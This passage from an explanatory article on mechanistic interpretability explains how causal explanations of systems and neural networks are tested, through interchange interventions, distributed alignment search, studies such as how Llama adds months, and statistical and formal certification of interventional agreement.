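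| M = 3X, and Z = 2M/3 + 3 | M = 2X, and Z = M + 3 | Set M, or set X and read M |
| M causes Y | X causes both, and M has no effect on Y | Set M |
| Y switches on when M reaches 1 | Y switches on when M reaches 2, and M is normally only 0 or 2 | Set M to 1 |
| X causes M and Y separately | X causes M, which causes Y | Set M |

In the third row, both models give Z = 2X + 3, so they agree on Z whenever someone sets X. But under do(M = 6), the true value of Z is 9, while the false model predicts 7.

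Observational, functional and information-theoretic measures all failed to detect the errors consistently. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected only the fourth and fifth. The only measures to detect all six were two versions of the researchers' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

The Causal Abstraction Error is an average error that includes interventions on unmapped variables. The top-down version works as follows:

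1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and their values.
2. Choose at random a low-level state that the state map turns into those values.
3. In some runs, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run both models and measure the distance between the prediction and the summarised outcome.
5. Average the distances over all the runs.

The bottom-up version starts with a random low-level intervention and translates it upwards. Both versions give 0 to the same models, but their other scores can differ. The firm, for example, scored 0.083 on one and 0.125 on the other. For a gene network whose high-level rule was reversed, the top-down version gave higher errors because the bottom-up version drew only low-level states that ordinary inputs can produce.

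Without step 3, the measure missed the first two errors in the table. With the unmapped resource, the false model scored close to 0 without this step and close to 1 with it.

For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell valid models from broken ones nearly every time. The gas needed more because its simulations varied more from run to run. These tests compared repeated scores of a valid model with repeated scores of a broken one. Someone testing a new model has no valid version to compare it with, and needs more than 30 interventions to find an error that few interventions trigger.

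Step 3 can also cause false alarms. In the fifth experiment, overwriting unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into a state it never normally reaches. This raised the valid model's score and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

In the gas example, the error rises when a good model is used outside the conditions it was made for. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure from volume and temperature with an error of 0.023. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction, had an error of 0.014. Both errors rose to about 0.59 when the gas was out of equilibrium. As density increased, the ideal gas law became inaccurate first, and eventually both laws failed almost completely. Changing the exponent of temperature in the ideal gas law from 1 to 0.5 raised its error to about 0.7.

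Small differences between scores are less reliable. Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful in most conditions at low density, but their results support this only for predicting pressure. The ideal gas law had the lower error for predicting volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044), and each error is based on only 10 samples.

The comparison has other limits. The researchers wrote the state maps using established knowledge of each system, whereas someone explaining an unfamiliar system has to find the map too, and a sufficiently contrived map could make a poor explanation pass. For the gas, the animals, the magnet and the processor, the simulators already output the high-level quantities, so the state map doesn't need to summarise anything. Every high-level model is deterministic, so the results don't show how well the measure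 works for explanations that involve chance.

Most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables, so step 3 is irrelevant to them. Méloux and colleagues name the logic circuit and the gene network as the exceptions, but elsewhere they describe the logic circuit as having none. The evidence for intervening on unmapped variables therefore comes mainly from the two small experiments they designed to test it. They also chose the broken versions and developed the winning measure themselves. They suggest that future comparisons include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations.

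## Running the test on a neural network

To test a causal model of a neural network, researchers copy internal values from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. This operation is an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. Researchers don't need to know beforehand which pattern of activations stands for "the sum so far is 9", because they can copy it from a run on an input with that sum.

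Geiger and colleagues described the procedure in 2021. Spelled out, it has six steps:

1. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result.
2. State which part of the network holds each variable.
3. Choose pairs of inputs, and call one input in each pair the base and the other the source.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations in the part that should hold the variable. Then run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and let the rest of the computation continue.
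5. In the causal model, set the variable to its value on the source and compute the output for the base.
6. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the outputs agree. It equals 1 minus an average abstraction error, where the distance between two outputs is 0 if they agree and 1 otherwise. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that causal abstraction theory does not specify which interventions to test, so an IIA means little without a description of the pairs.

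In 2025 Geiger and colleagues defined the state map for an intermediate variable by running both models on the same inputs, so nobody has to write it by hand. If an input produces a certain pattern in the network and gives the variable the value 9, the map assigns 9 to that pattern. If two inputs produce the same pattern but give the variable different values, the hypothesis is false.

### Adding three numbers

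Suppose a network has learned to add three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y:

S = x + y  
output = S + z

A researcher suspects that a group of units, L, holds S. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. With S set to 9 on the base input, the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12 on the base input when L is set to its values from the source, this pair supports the hypothesis.

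But a rival algorithm could add y and z first:

S = y + z  
output = x + S

Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so no test of ordinary behaviour can distinguish them. This swap doesn't either. If L holds y + z, its value on the source is 11, and the output after the swap is 1 + 11 = 12. The researcher needs a different source, such as (4, 5, 7). The first algorithm then predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and the rival predicts 1 + 12 = 13.

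A swap in effect replaces the digits that L depends on and leaves the others unchanged, so the two predictions are the same whenever x and z change by the same amount between base and source. This happens for only 6.7% of all pairs, so a random sample would soon distinguish the algorithms, but a few simple examples chosen by hand might not.

The table shows the output after a swap into the base (1, 2, 3), depending on what L really holds.

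| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the last source separates all five possibilities.

For a small enough task, researchers can run every swap. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues did this for a network they had built by hand to solve the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. With three possible shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to swap either variable alone and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both from two different sources. The network and the causal model gave the same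 answer every time.

Some swaps are poor tests because they should leave the output unchanged. If the base and the source are the same input, for instance, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. In a task with two equally common answers, swapping a part that does nothing can give an IIA of about 50%. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for input pairs on which the swap should change the answer.

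### Finding a variable is not the same as finding its use

Researchers often look for a variable in a network by training a probe, a small model that reads the variable's value from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it.

Geiger and colleagues proved this with another network that adds three numbers. It has three hidden units:

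H₁ = x + y  
H₂ = x + y + z  
H₃ = z  
output = H₂

A probe can read x + y from H₁ without error, but the output doesn't depend on H₁. Copying H₁ from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) therefore leaves the output at 6, while the hypothesis that H₁ holds S predicts 12. Over all pairs of inputs, this hypothesis has an IIA of 6.7%, all of it from pairs in which x + y is the same for the base and the source.

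The same paper found a similar gap in a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps showed that only a few of these locations affected the answer as the relation should.

Probes still help researchers decide where to look. A linear probe picks out directions in the space of activations, and researchers can then swap the values along those directions.

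### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 experiments tested one location after another and relied on the assumption that each variable has its own group of neurons. For BERT, this took 154 rounds of swaps, averaging more than an hour each. But a neuron can contribute to several variables at once, and then there might be no group of whole neurons that passes the test.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "P and Q". Each input is 0 or 1, and the network has two hidden neurons:

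H₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q  
H₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q  
output = true if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8, and otherwise false

The network computes the correct output for all four inputs. The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the neurons hold P and Q rotated by that angle.

Suppose a researcher guesses that H₁ holds P. In the base input, P = 0 and Q = 1, and in the source input both are 1. Replacing the base's P with the source's should make the output true. But the swap combines H₁ = 0.60 from the source with H₂ = 0.94 from the base. These sum to 1.54, so the network outputs false. The hypothesis seems to fail, even though the network plainly uses P.

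Rotating the activations back by 20° gives two new quantities:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = P  
Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = Q

If the researcher swaps Y₁ and then undoes the rotation, the neurons have the values 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network answers true, as the algorithm predicts. The first test failed because it intervened along the wrong axes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. Let h be the list of activations at one location, and let R be a table whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is

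new h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along the k directions. The formula replaces the base's coordinates along those directions with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. In the example, R has the single column (0.94, 0.34).

The search starts from a random R and improves it by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce a measure of error:

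loss = sum over pairs of −log(probability that the network gives the causal model's answer after the swap)

Training changes only R, while the network and the causal model stay fixed. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had used this kind of objective to train the network itself until its internal structure matched a chosen causal model.

The researcher still has to choose the location and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of directions, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. Searching many locations remains slow. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first shortlists locations where a swap changes the network's outputs in much the same way as swapping the variable changes the causal model's outputs. On a multiple-choice task, running DAS only on the shortlist was about 20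 times as fast as the full search and nearly as accurate.

Training fits R to the training pairs, so the researcher has to measure IIA on other pairs. The 2023 paper did not do this in its main tables. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, it reports an IIA of 100% with DAS, compared with 60% for the best groups of whole neurons that a search found. Both scores are on training pairs and come from the best of three runs. Chang and colleagues use three separate sets of pairs, one to find candidate locations, one to choose the settings and one for the final score.

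Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random, untrained networks, which solved hierarchical equality only at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because so many random directions include some that happen to change the output in the right way. Alignment maps more flexible than a rotation increase this risk of raising IIA in a network that cannot do the task.

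Even a perfect score on held-out pairs doesn't show that the network has computed the variable at that location. If L stores x and y side by side without adding them, it still passes every test for S = x + y, because copying both digits also copies their sum. A researcher can check for this by looking within L for a part that holds x alone. Swapping that part from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would make the network output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

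The 2023 paper ran this check on two networks by training a second rotation inside the first. In the hierarchical equality network, the part that held "the first pair matches" contained no usable record of the first object, whose IIA was 51%, about chance. The network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects. The other network was BERT, trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The relation between the two words had an IIA of 100%, but part of the same location held the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the location stored the two words rather than their relation.

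### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these methods to choose between two algorithms that give the same answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums. When the interval was no longer than one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

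Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, so Llama might find the month six months after August by moving six places round the circle. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert that into February.

The researchers first used DAS to find where Llama combines the month with the step. They trained it separately for each task, using at most 16 directions. One swap copies the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer from June to December. Such swaps worked nearly every time when made just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after the block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the answer rose to 100%. The same pattern appeared in the other tasks, including ordinary addition. For each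 task, the researchers reported results for the number of directions that scored best on the test pairs, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

These results locate the calculation, but either algorithm could produce them. To separate the two, the researchers swapped values between different tasks:

- **From sums to months.** They copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. If Llama uses ordinary addition, it should answer February. It did so about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. For all three cyclic tasks, at least 40% of such swaps gave the predicted answer.
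- **From months to sums.** They copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. A position on a circle of months would be the same for 2 and 14, but Llama answered 14. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted number, and none gave a month.

The second figure counts answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that Llama may not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, since the sums are always small.

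Swaps also helped explain some of Llama's mistakes. When Llama wrongly answered a question such as "twenty months after October", copying its internal result into an addition problem produced the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Probes alone would have suggested the wrong algorithm. They detected the circle of months at the word for the starting month across successive layers. But at the position where Llama does the calculation, they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs.

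The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Setting all 28 to zero cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the others in the block to zero left accuracy at 86%. The neurons work in groups, and each group tracks the sum in a cycle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The group with a cycle of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even.

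This is good evidence against a calculation on the circle of months, because that algorithm can't explain why Llama distinguishes 9 from 21. The evidence that ordinary addition fully explains Llama's behavior is weaker, since many swaps between tasks failed. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only steps forward in time, and did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February.

### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

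An IIA of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for most inputs and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for telling which:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output, and look for large groups of inputs with links between at least 98% of the pairs.
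4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and check that the hypothesis holds for new inputs in the good group.

The last step is necessary because the method picks the groups for their high scores, so a high score on the inputs used to pick them proves little.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, which they had trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". A, B and C were each true half the time. They deliberately tested the incomplete hypothesis that one early location held the final answer, and found an IIA of about 78%.

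In one of the groups, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. A location that held only C would therefore look as if it held the answer, which explains the overall score. Such a location would score about 81% across all inputs, close to the observed score. If C is true in the source, which happens half the time, the swap always gives the predicted answer. If C is false, the swap works only when "A and B" has the same truth value in both inputs, which happens 10 times in 16.

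So the hypothesis needed a separate variable for "A and B". Repeating the procedure on that variable split it into A and B, which recovered the whole formula. According to Li and colleagues, this also showed that the network was not using the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, answered questions about lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds a statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions. The good group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier given only the statement's position selected new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features of the network's activations reached 98%,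 so position does not fully explain where the hypothesis holds.

The third test was less informative. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that holds the language spoken in a city, and found an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs. The method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98% each, but these groups do not show that the hypothesis holds even for English or Spanish. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change anything, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Swaps between languages are more informative, and most of them failed.

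The method needs a starting hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tested it mainly on hypotheses with one variable. They expect large groups with a high IIA to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### What IIA leaves unchecked

The full definition of causal abstraction compares every variable in the high-level model with the summarised state of the network, but IIA compares only the outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses the high-level model's variables and equations only through the answers they produce. Their method drops the high-level algorithm, and the researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should give.

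Suppose a network adds four numbers, and the hypothesis is

S = w + x  
T = S + y  
output = T + z

After a swap of S, the full test would check that the location for T now holds the new S + y, but IIA checks only the final sum. If the network computed the output directly from S and stored T without using it, every swap of S would still pass. Swapping T would expose the mistake, so a tester should swap every variable in the model, alone and together with the others.

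IIA also can't be used to determine a variable's scale. If L holds 2(x + y) and the network halves it later, the swaps give the same outputs as if L held x + y. This rarely matters in a neural network, whose activations have no natural units, but it can matter for a model of a physical system.

Unmapped variables are another gap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how DAS sets aside part of the activations as irrelevant. During a swap, this part keeps its values from the base. If it contains a second copy of S that also affects the output, the swap will usually fail, because the copy still has the old value.

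But some errors never show up this way. In the backup route that Méloux and colleagues built, the two unmapped variables are equal on every input and remain equal when M is swapped, so IIA missed that error. It also missed the one caused by an unmapped resource.

A swap can only set a variable to a value that some input produces. In the example with three digits, S is always a whole number from 0 to 18. A researcher could set L to a pattern that no input produces, but the state map assigns no value to that pattern, so the high-level model makes no prediction about it. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports the hypothesis for the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

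This limit matters to anyone who wants to control a network by changing its activations directly. Feucht and colleagues tried to move Llama's answer to a chosen month by changing the features that track the sum. In all these experiments, they set the features to ten times their usual size. They could not have predicted the effect of such large changes from a high IIA for ordinary swaps.

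## How many interventions to run, and what they certify

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 interventions and the high-level model correctly predicts the results of 950. The tester can use statistics to estimate how far the model's true average accuracy is likely to be from 95%. But they need further assumptions or a proof to know whether the model is right about a particular intervention they did not run.

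### Estimating average agreement

In neural network research, a typical test reports one score from a few thousand interventions, with no margin of error. Asiaee (2026) explains how to add one in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The tester first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring each test from 0 to 1. The tester then estimates the average score, weighted by those probabilities. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such average.

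For the network that adds three digits, the declaration might be "draw the base and the source independently from the 1,000 possible inputs, and swap S". There are a million such pairs. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of random pairs to run. The observed average lies within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

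For a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so n must be at least 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, which rounds up to 738 tests. If 700 of the 738 swaps agree, the tester can report 94.9% agreement, with an interval from 89.9% to 99.9%.

The formula does not contain the number of possible interventions, so a network with billions of possible swaps needs the same number of tests. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tests, and a margin of ±0.01 takes 18,445. The tests must also be independent draws from the declared distributions, so 738 variations on one sentence would not support a claim about sentences in general.

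Testing many parts of a network and reporting the best one requires a further correction, because the best score is partly due to luck. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. To have 95% confidence in all 144 intervals at once, a tester can allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/144, which raises the number of tests per head from 738 to 1,732.

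### Stopping when the result looks good

The guarantee from 738 tests holds only if the tester chose that number in advance. In practice, people watch the results arrive and are tempted to stop as soon as the interval clears their target. Each additional look makes it more likely that the interval will clear the target by chance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls stopping this way a well-known form of "p-hacking".

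Clinical trials have the same problem. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the probability that a trial of a useless treatment will appear to show an effect if researchers apply the usual 5% threshold each time they check the data and stop at the first significant result.

| Number of looks | Probability of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
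| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each test. With probability 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the tester can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason.

Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5% error probability among the looks. The first look gets 3.04%, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, so that the shares add up to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval for each look. After 738 tests the margin is ±0.109 instead of ±0.05, and reaching ±0.05 takes 4,172 tests. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive narrower intervals. One of their formulas gives ±0.076 after 738 tests, and they report that the best versions are less than twice as wide as an ordinary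 interval.

These margins allow for scores that vary as much as possible. When an explanation is nearly always right, its scores barely vary, and a method based on betting can take advantage of this. For each possible value m of the average disagreement, the tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and after each test multiplies it by

1 + λ × (disagreement − m)

where λ is a bet that the tester fixes before seeing the result. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore rule out m, with 95% confidence, once its capital reaches 20.

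Suppose an explanation never disagrees with the network, and the tester wants to rule out an average disagreement of 5%. With λ = −1/2, the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each test multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, so the capital passes 20 after 122 tests. Asiaee's program starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it as it goes. It took 125 tests to certify at least 95% agreement for such an explanation, compared with 4,172 for the simple sequence.

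Asiaee also tested the betting intervals in simulations, checking the interval after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% intervals contained the true average in 96.6% of 500 runs.

### Hunting for failures without biasing the score

A tester who finds a failure will want to try similar interventions, but these extra tests make the model look worse than it is under the declared distribution. To correct for this, the tester can weight each result by the intervention's declared probability divided by its actual probability of being drawn.

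For example, suppose that 10% of the declared interventions are hard, and that the model fails on half of these and none of the rest. The true disagreement is then 5%. If a tester draws half the tests from the declared distribution and half from the hard interventions alone, 55% of all tests are hard, and the unweighted disagreement averages 27.5%. Weighting each hard test by 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, brings the average back to 5%.

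Drawing a share of the tests from the declared distribution keeps the weights small. If the share is half, no weight can exceed 2. The tester may choose the remaining tests in any way that uses only earlier results.

In Asiaee's experiments, a sampler that concentrated on past failures needed more tests than random sampling. To certify at least 90% agreement for a model whose true agreement was about 92%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and the failure-focused sampler took 3,800. To show that a poor model agreed less than 70% of the time, the medians were 88 for random sampling and 118 for the failure-focused sampler. The poor model failed on nearly half of all tests, so its failures were easy to find without targeting them. The experiment does not show how much targeting helps when failures are rare.

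### How the score moves with the choice of interventions

Asiaee applied these methods to a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The simpler models were versions of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, the full network and a reduced version processed the same image, while each retained unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from another image. The score was the share of tests in which both networks named the same digit.

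| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement when 10% of units are swapped | Tests to certify 90%, by betting | Tests to certify 90%, simple sequence | Agreement when 50% are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep those that vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 0.689 |
| Merge similar units | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 0.559 |
| Keep a random selection | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 | 0.521 |

The best reduced network agrees with the original 99% of the time under mild swaps and 69% of the time under severe ones. Both figures are accurate to within a few percentage points, so more tests would not reconcile them. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

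The score also depends on how disagreement is measured. With 50% of units swapped, one model scored 0.674 when Asiaee compared only the digits the networks named, and 0.578 when Asiaee compared the networks' probabilities for all ten digits. With 20% or less swapped, the two measures gave similar scores.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) draws the same distinction for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. The circuit they find may change if they sample different inputs, intervene differently or change the search settings, and a confidence interval covers only the variation from sampling.

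Asiaee's second experiment tested the claim that certain attention heads make GPT-2 Small continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Each test ran the network on an altered prompt, restored those heads' activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the lost preference for "Mary" over "John" came back. A set of 13 heads restored 97.2% on average, and betting certified at least 95% after 357 tests. The simple sequence could not do so within the limit of 2,000 tests.

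But a set of only three heads restored 96.4%, so the certified figure shows that the 13 heads are enough to restore most of the behaviour, not that all 13 are needed.

### Certifying interventions that nobody ran

If one kind of intervention makes up 1 in 10,000 of the declared interventions, a sample of 738 has only a 7% chance of including it, even though somebody may plan to use that kind.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, developed a method that can cover such cases, called interventional separation selection:

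1. List every candidate causal model that fits the observations.
2. Find an allowed intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results.
3. Run it on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every allowed intervention.

If the true model is on the list at the start, step 3 never removes it, because it always predicts the system's behaviour correctly. At the end, all the remaining candidates, including the true model, make the same predictions for every allowed intervention. Any remaining candidate is therefore right about all of these interventions, even those that nobody ran. The tester can tell when to stop without knowing which candidate is true.

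For example, suppose a unit in a network outputs either 0 or 1 for each handwritten digit. In every recorded image, digits from 0 to 4 ("small") are green and digits from 5 to 9 ("large") are red. The unit outputs 0 for the small green digits and 1 for the large red ones. Four candidate explanations of the unit's output fit these recordings.

| The unit detects | Small and green (recorded) | Large and red (recorded) | Small and red (never recorded) | Large and green (never recorded) |
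|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large digits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ink | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits that are large and red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits that are large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tester recolours a small digit red. If the unit outputs 0, only the first and third rows fit the result. The tester then recolours a large digit green. If the unit outputs 1, only "large digits" fits both results.

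With one digit, the tester has to run both interventions, so the method saves nothing. Khanzadeh and colleagues also studied networks that read three digits at once, each through a unit of this kind. Each unit has two unrecorded cases, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidates. The tester can choose from 21 interventions, each of which changes one or two of the six properties (the size and colour of each digit). Each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer, which can at best halve the list of candidates, so no method can guarantee finishing in fewer than six. Their method never needed more than six, and the results also determined the outcomes of the other 15.

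The tester can run fewer interventions because all 64 candidates share the assumptions that each unit responds only to its own digit and that the output depends only on the units. Once the tester knows how each unit responds to a change, these assumptions determine what happens when two things change together.

### What observations alone can guarantee

The causal hierarchy theorem established that observations leave some interventional facts open. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculate how much error this can force on anyone who relies on observations alone. Let R(P, P′) be the share of allowed interventions for which candidates P and P′ predict different results. Then for any method that learns only from observations,

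worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × the largest R(P, P′) among the candidates that fit

This holds because the method receives the same data whether P or P′ is true, so it produces its answer in the same way in both cases. Wherever P and P′ disagree, that answer must be wrong under at least one of them. Its errors under P and P′ therefore add up to at least R(P, P′), so at least one of them is R(P, P′)/2 or more.

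In the table, "large digits" and "red ink" give different predictions for both recolourings, so no observational method can guarantee an expected error below 50% on these two interventions. For the three-digit networks and their 21 interventions, the bound is 36%. More images do not lower this bound if none of them show small red digits or large green ones.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Khanzadeh and colleagues' main experiment used a continuous range of colours from green to red. Each image showed three digits. The first was a pointer. If the pointer was small, it selected the digit on the left, and if it was large, it selected the one on the right. The correct label was 1 if the selected digit was large and 0 otherwise. Large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could get every label right by reading either the shapes or the colours.

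The researchers trained ordinary image-recognition networks on such images. They then tested the networks on new images of the same kind, and on images in which they had recoloured one digit or replaced it with a digit of the other size. On these edited images, an output counts as an error if it differs from the label based on shape. In a second version of the training data, one digit in ten had a random colour.

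| Training images | Colour always follows size: error on new images | Colour always follows size: error on edits | One in ten random: error on new images | One in ten random: error on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0% | 26.4% | 3.9% | 25.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.0% | 26.5% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

When colour perfectly predicted the label in training, using 200 times as much data did not change the error on edited images. Labelling by colour and labelling by shape give different answers on 26.6% of the same edits, which suggests that these networks had learned to use colour. The networks trained with some random colours did slightly worse on new images but far better on edited ones, because their training data included combinations of colour and shape for which the two rules give different labels.

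The researchers then applied their method to 18 specially built networks. Each network had a separate section for each digit, ending in a single unit, and passed on the value of the unit that the pointer selected. The researchers wanted to find out how each unit responded to shape and colour. There were infinitely many candidates because the units could take any value in a range, so the researchers used an optimisation program to check whether any two surviving candidates still differed by more than 0.05 in the output probability.

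For the 15 networks whose design matched the candidates, certification took an average of 13.6 interventions per image and covered about 212 allowed recolourings. A recolouring was allowed if its total change was at most half the distance from green to red. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check the certificates by running every allowed intervention. Every certificate was correct when the true model was among the candidates, across 1,728 runs with various search rules and sets of interventions.

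Each certificate applies to edits of one image, so a new image needs a new round of interventions. The method also requires a finite list of allowed interventions. The researchers already knew which unit belonged to which digit, but in a network that spreads a variable over many neurons, a tester would first have to find the variable, for example with distributed alignment search.

### When the true model is not on the list

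If none of the candidates is true, the candidates that survive can still all agree, and nothing in the certificate shows that it is void. This happened for some images even in the 15 matching networks. Each unit's possible range was estimated from 3,000 recorded images, and for 4% of the images tested, the true values fell outside that range. Of the certificates issued for those images, 12% were wrong.

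The other three networks had a more serious mismatch. They had a unit for the pointer digit, as the candidates assumed, but chose between left and right through a separate reader. The unit and the reader both read the pointer's colour, and they agreed on every recorded image. The certificates were correct as long as the allowed interventions only recoloured or swapped digits, because the candidates still described the networks' behaviour.

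The certificates failed when the researchers also allowed interventions that overwrote the pointer's unit. All the candidates predicted that this could change which digit the network selected, but it had no effect. The method runs only interventions on which candidates disagree, so it never tested this shared prediction. With the larger of two limits on the size of the changes, 97% of the runs ended in a void certificate.

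Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a separate round of random interventions after certification. Twenty such checks exposed 69% of the void certificates. If a certificate is wrong about a share ρ of the allowed interventions, the number of checks needed to expose it with probability 1 − β is about

ln(1/β) / ρ

A tester needs 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error in a certificate that is wrong for 5% of interventions, and 300 checks if it is wrong for 1%. Twenty checks are enough only if the certificate is wrong for at least 15%.

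These checks reintroduce the limits of sampling. A certificate that passes them is exact if the true model was on the list. Otherwise, the tester knows only that the certificate is probably right about most of the allowed interventions.

### Proving agreement over a whole range

When the equations of the detailed system are known, as with a neural network, a tester can sometimes prove agreement without a list of candidate interventions. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in small image-recognition networks. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at zero or at its average values and checking that the output barely changes. Hadad and colleagues instead require the output to stay within a set tolerance for every combination of values the rest of the network can take as its input varies over a continuous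 range.

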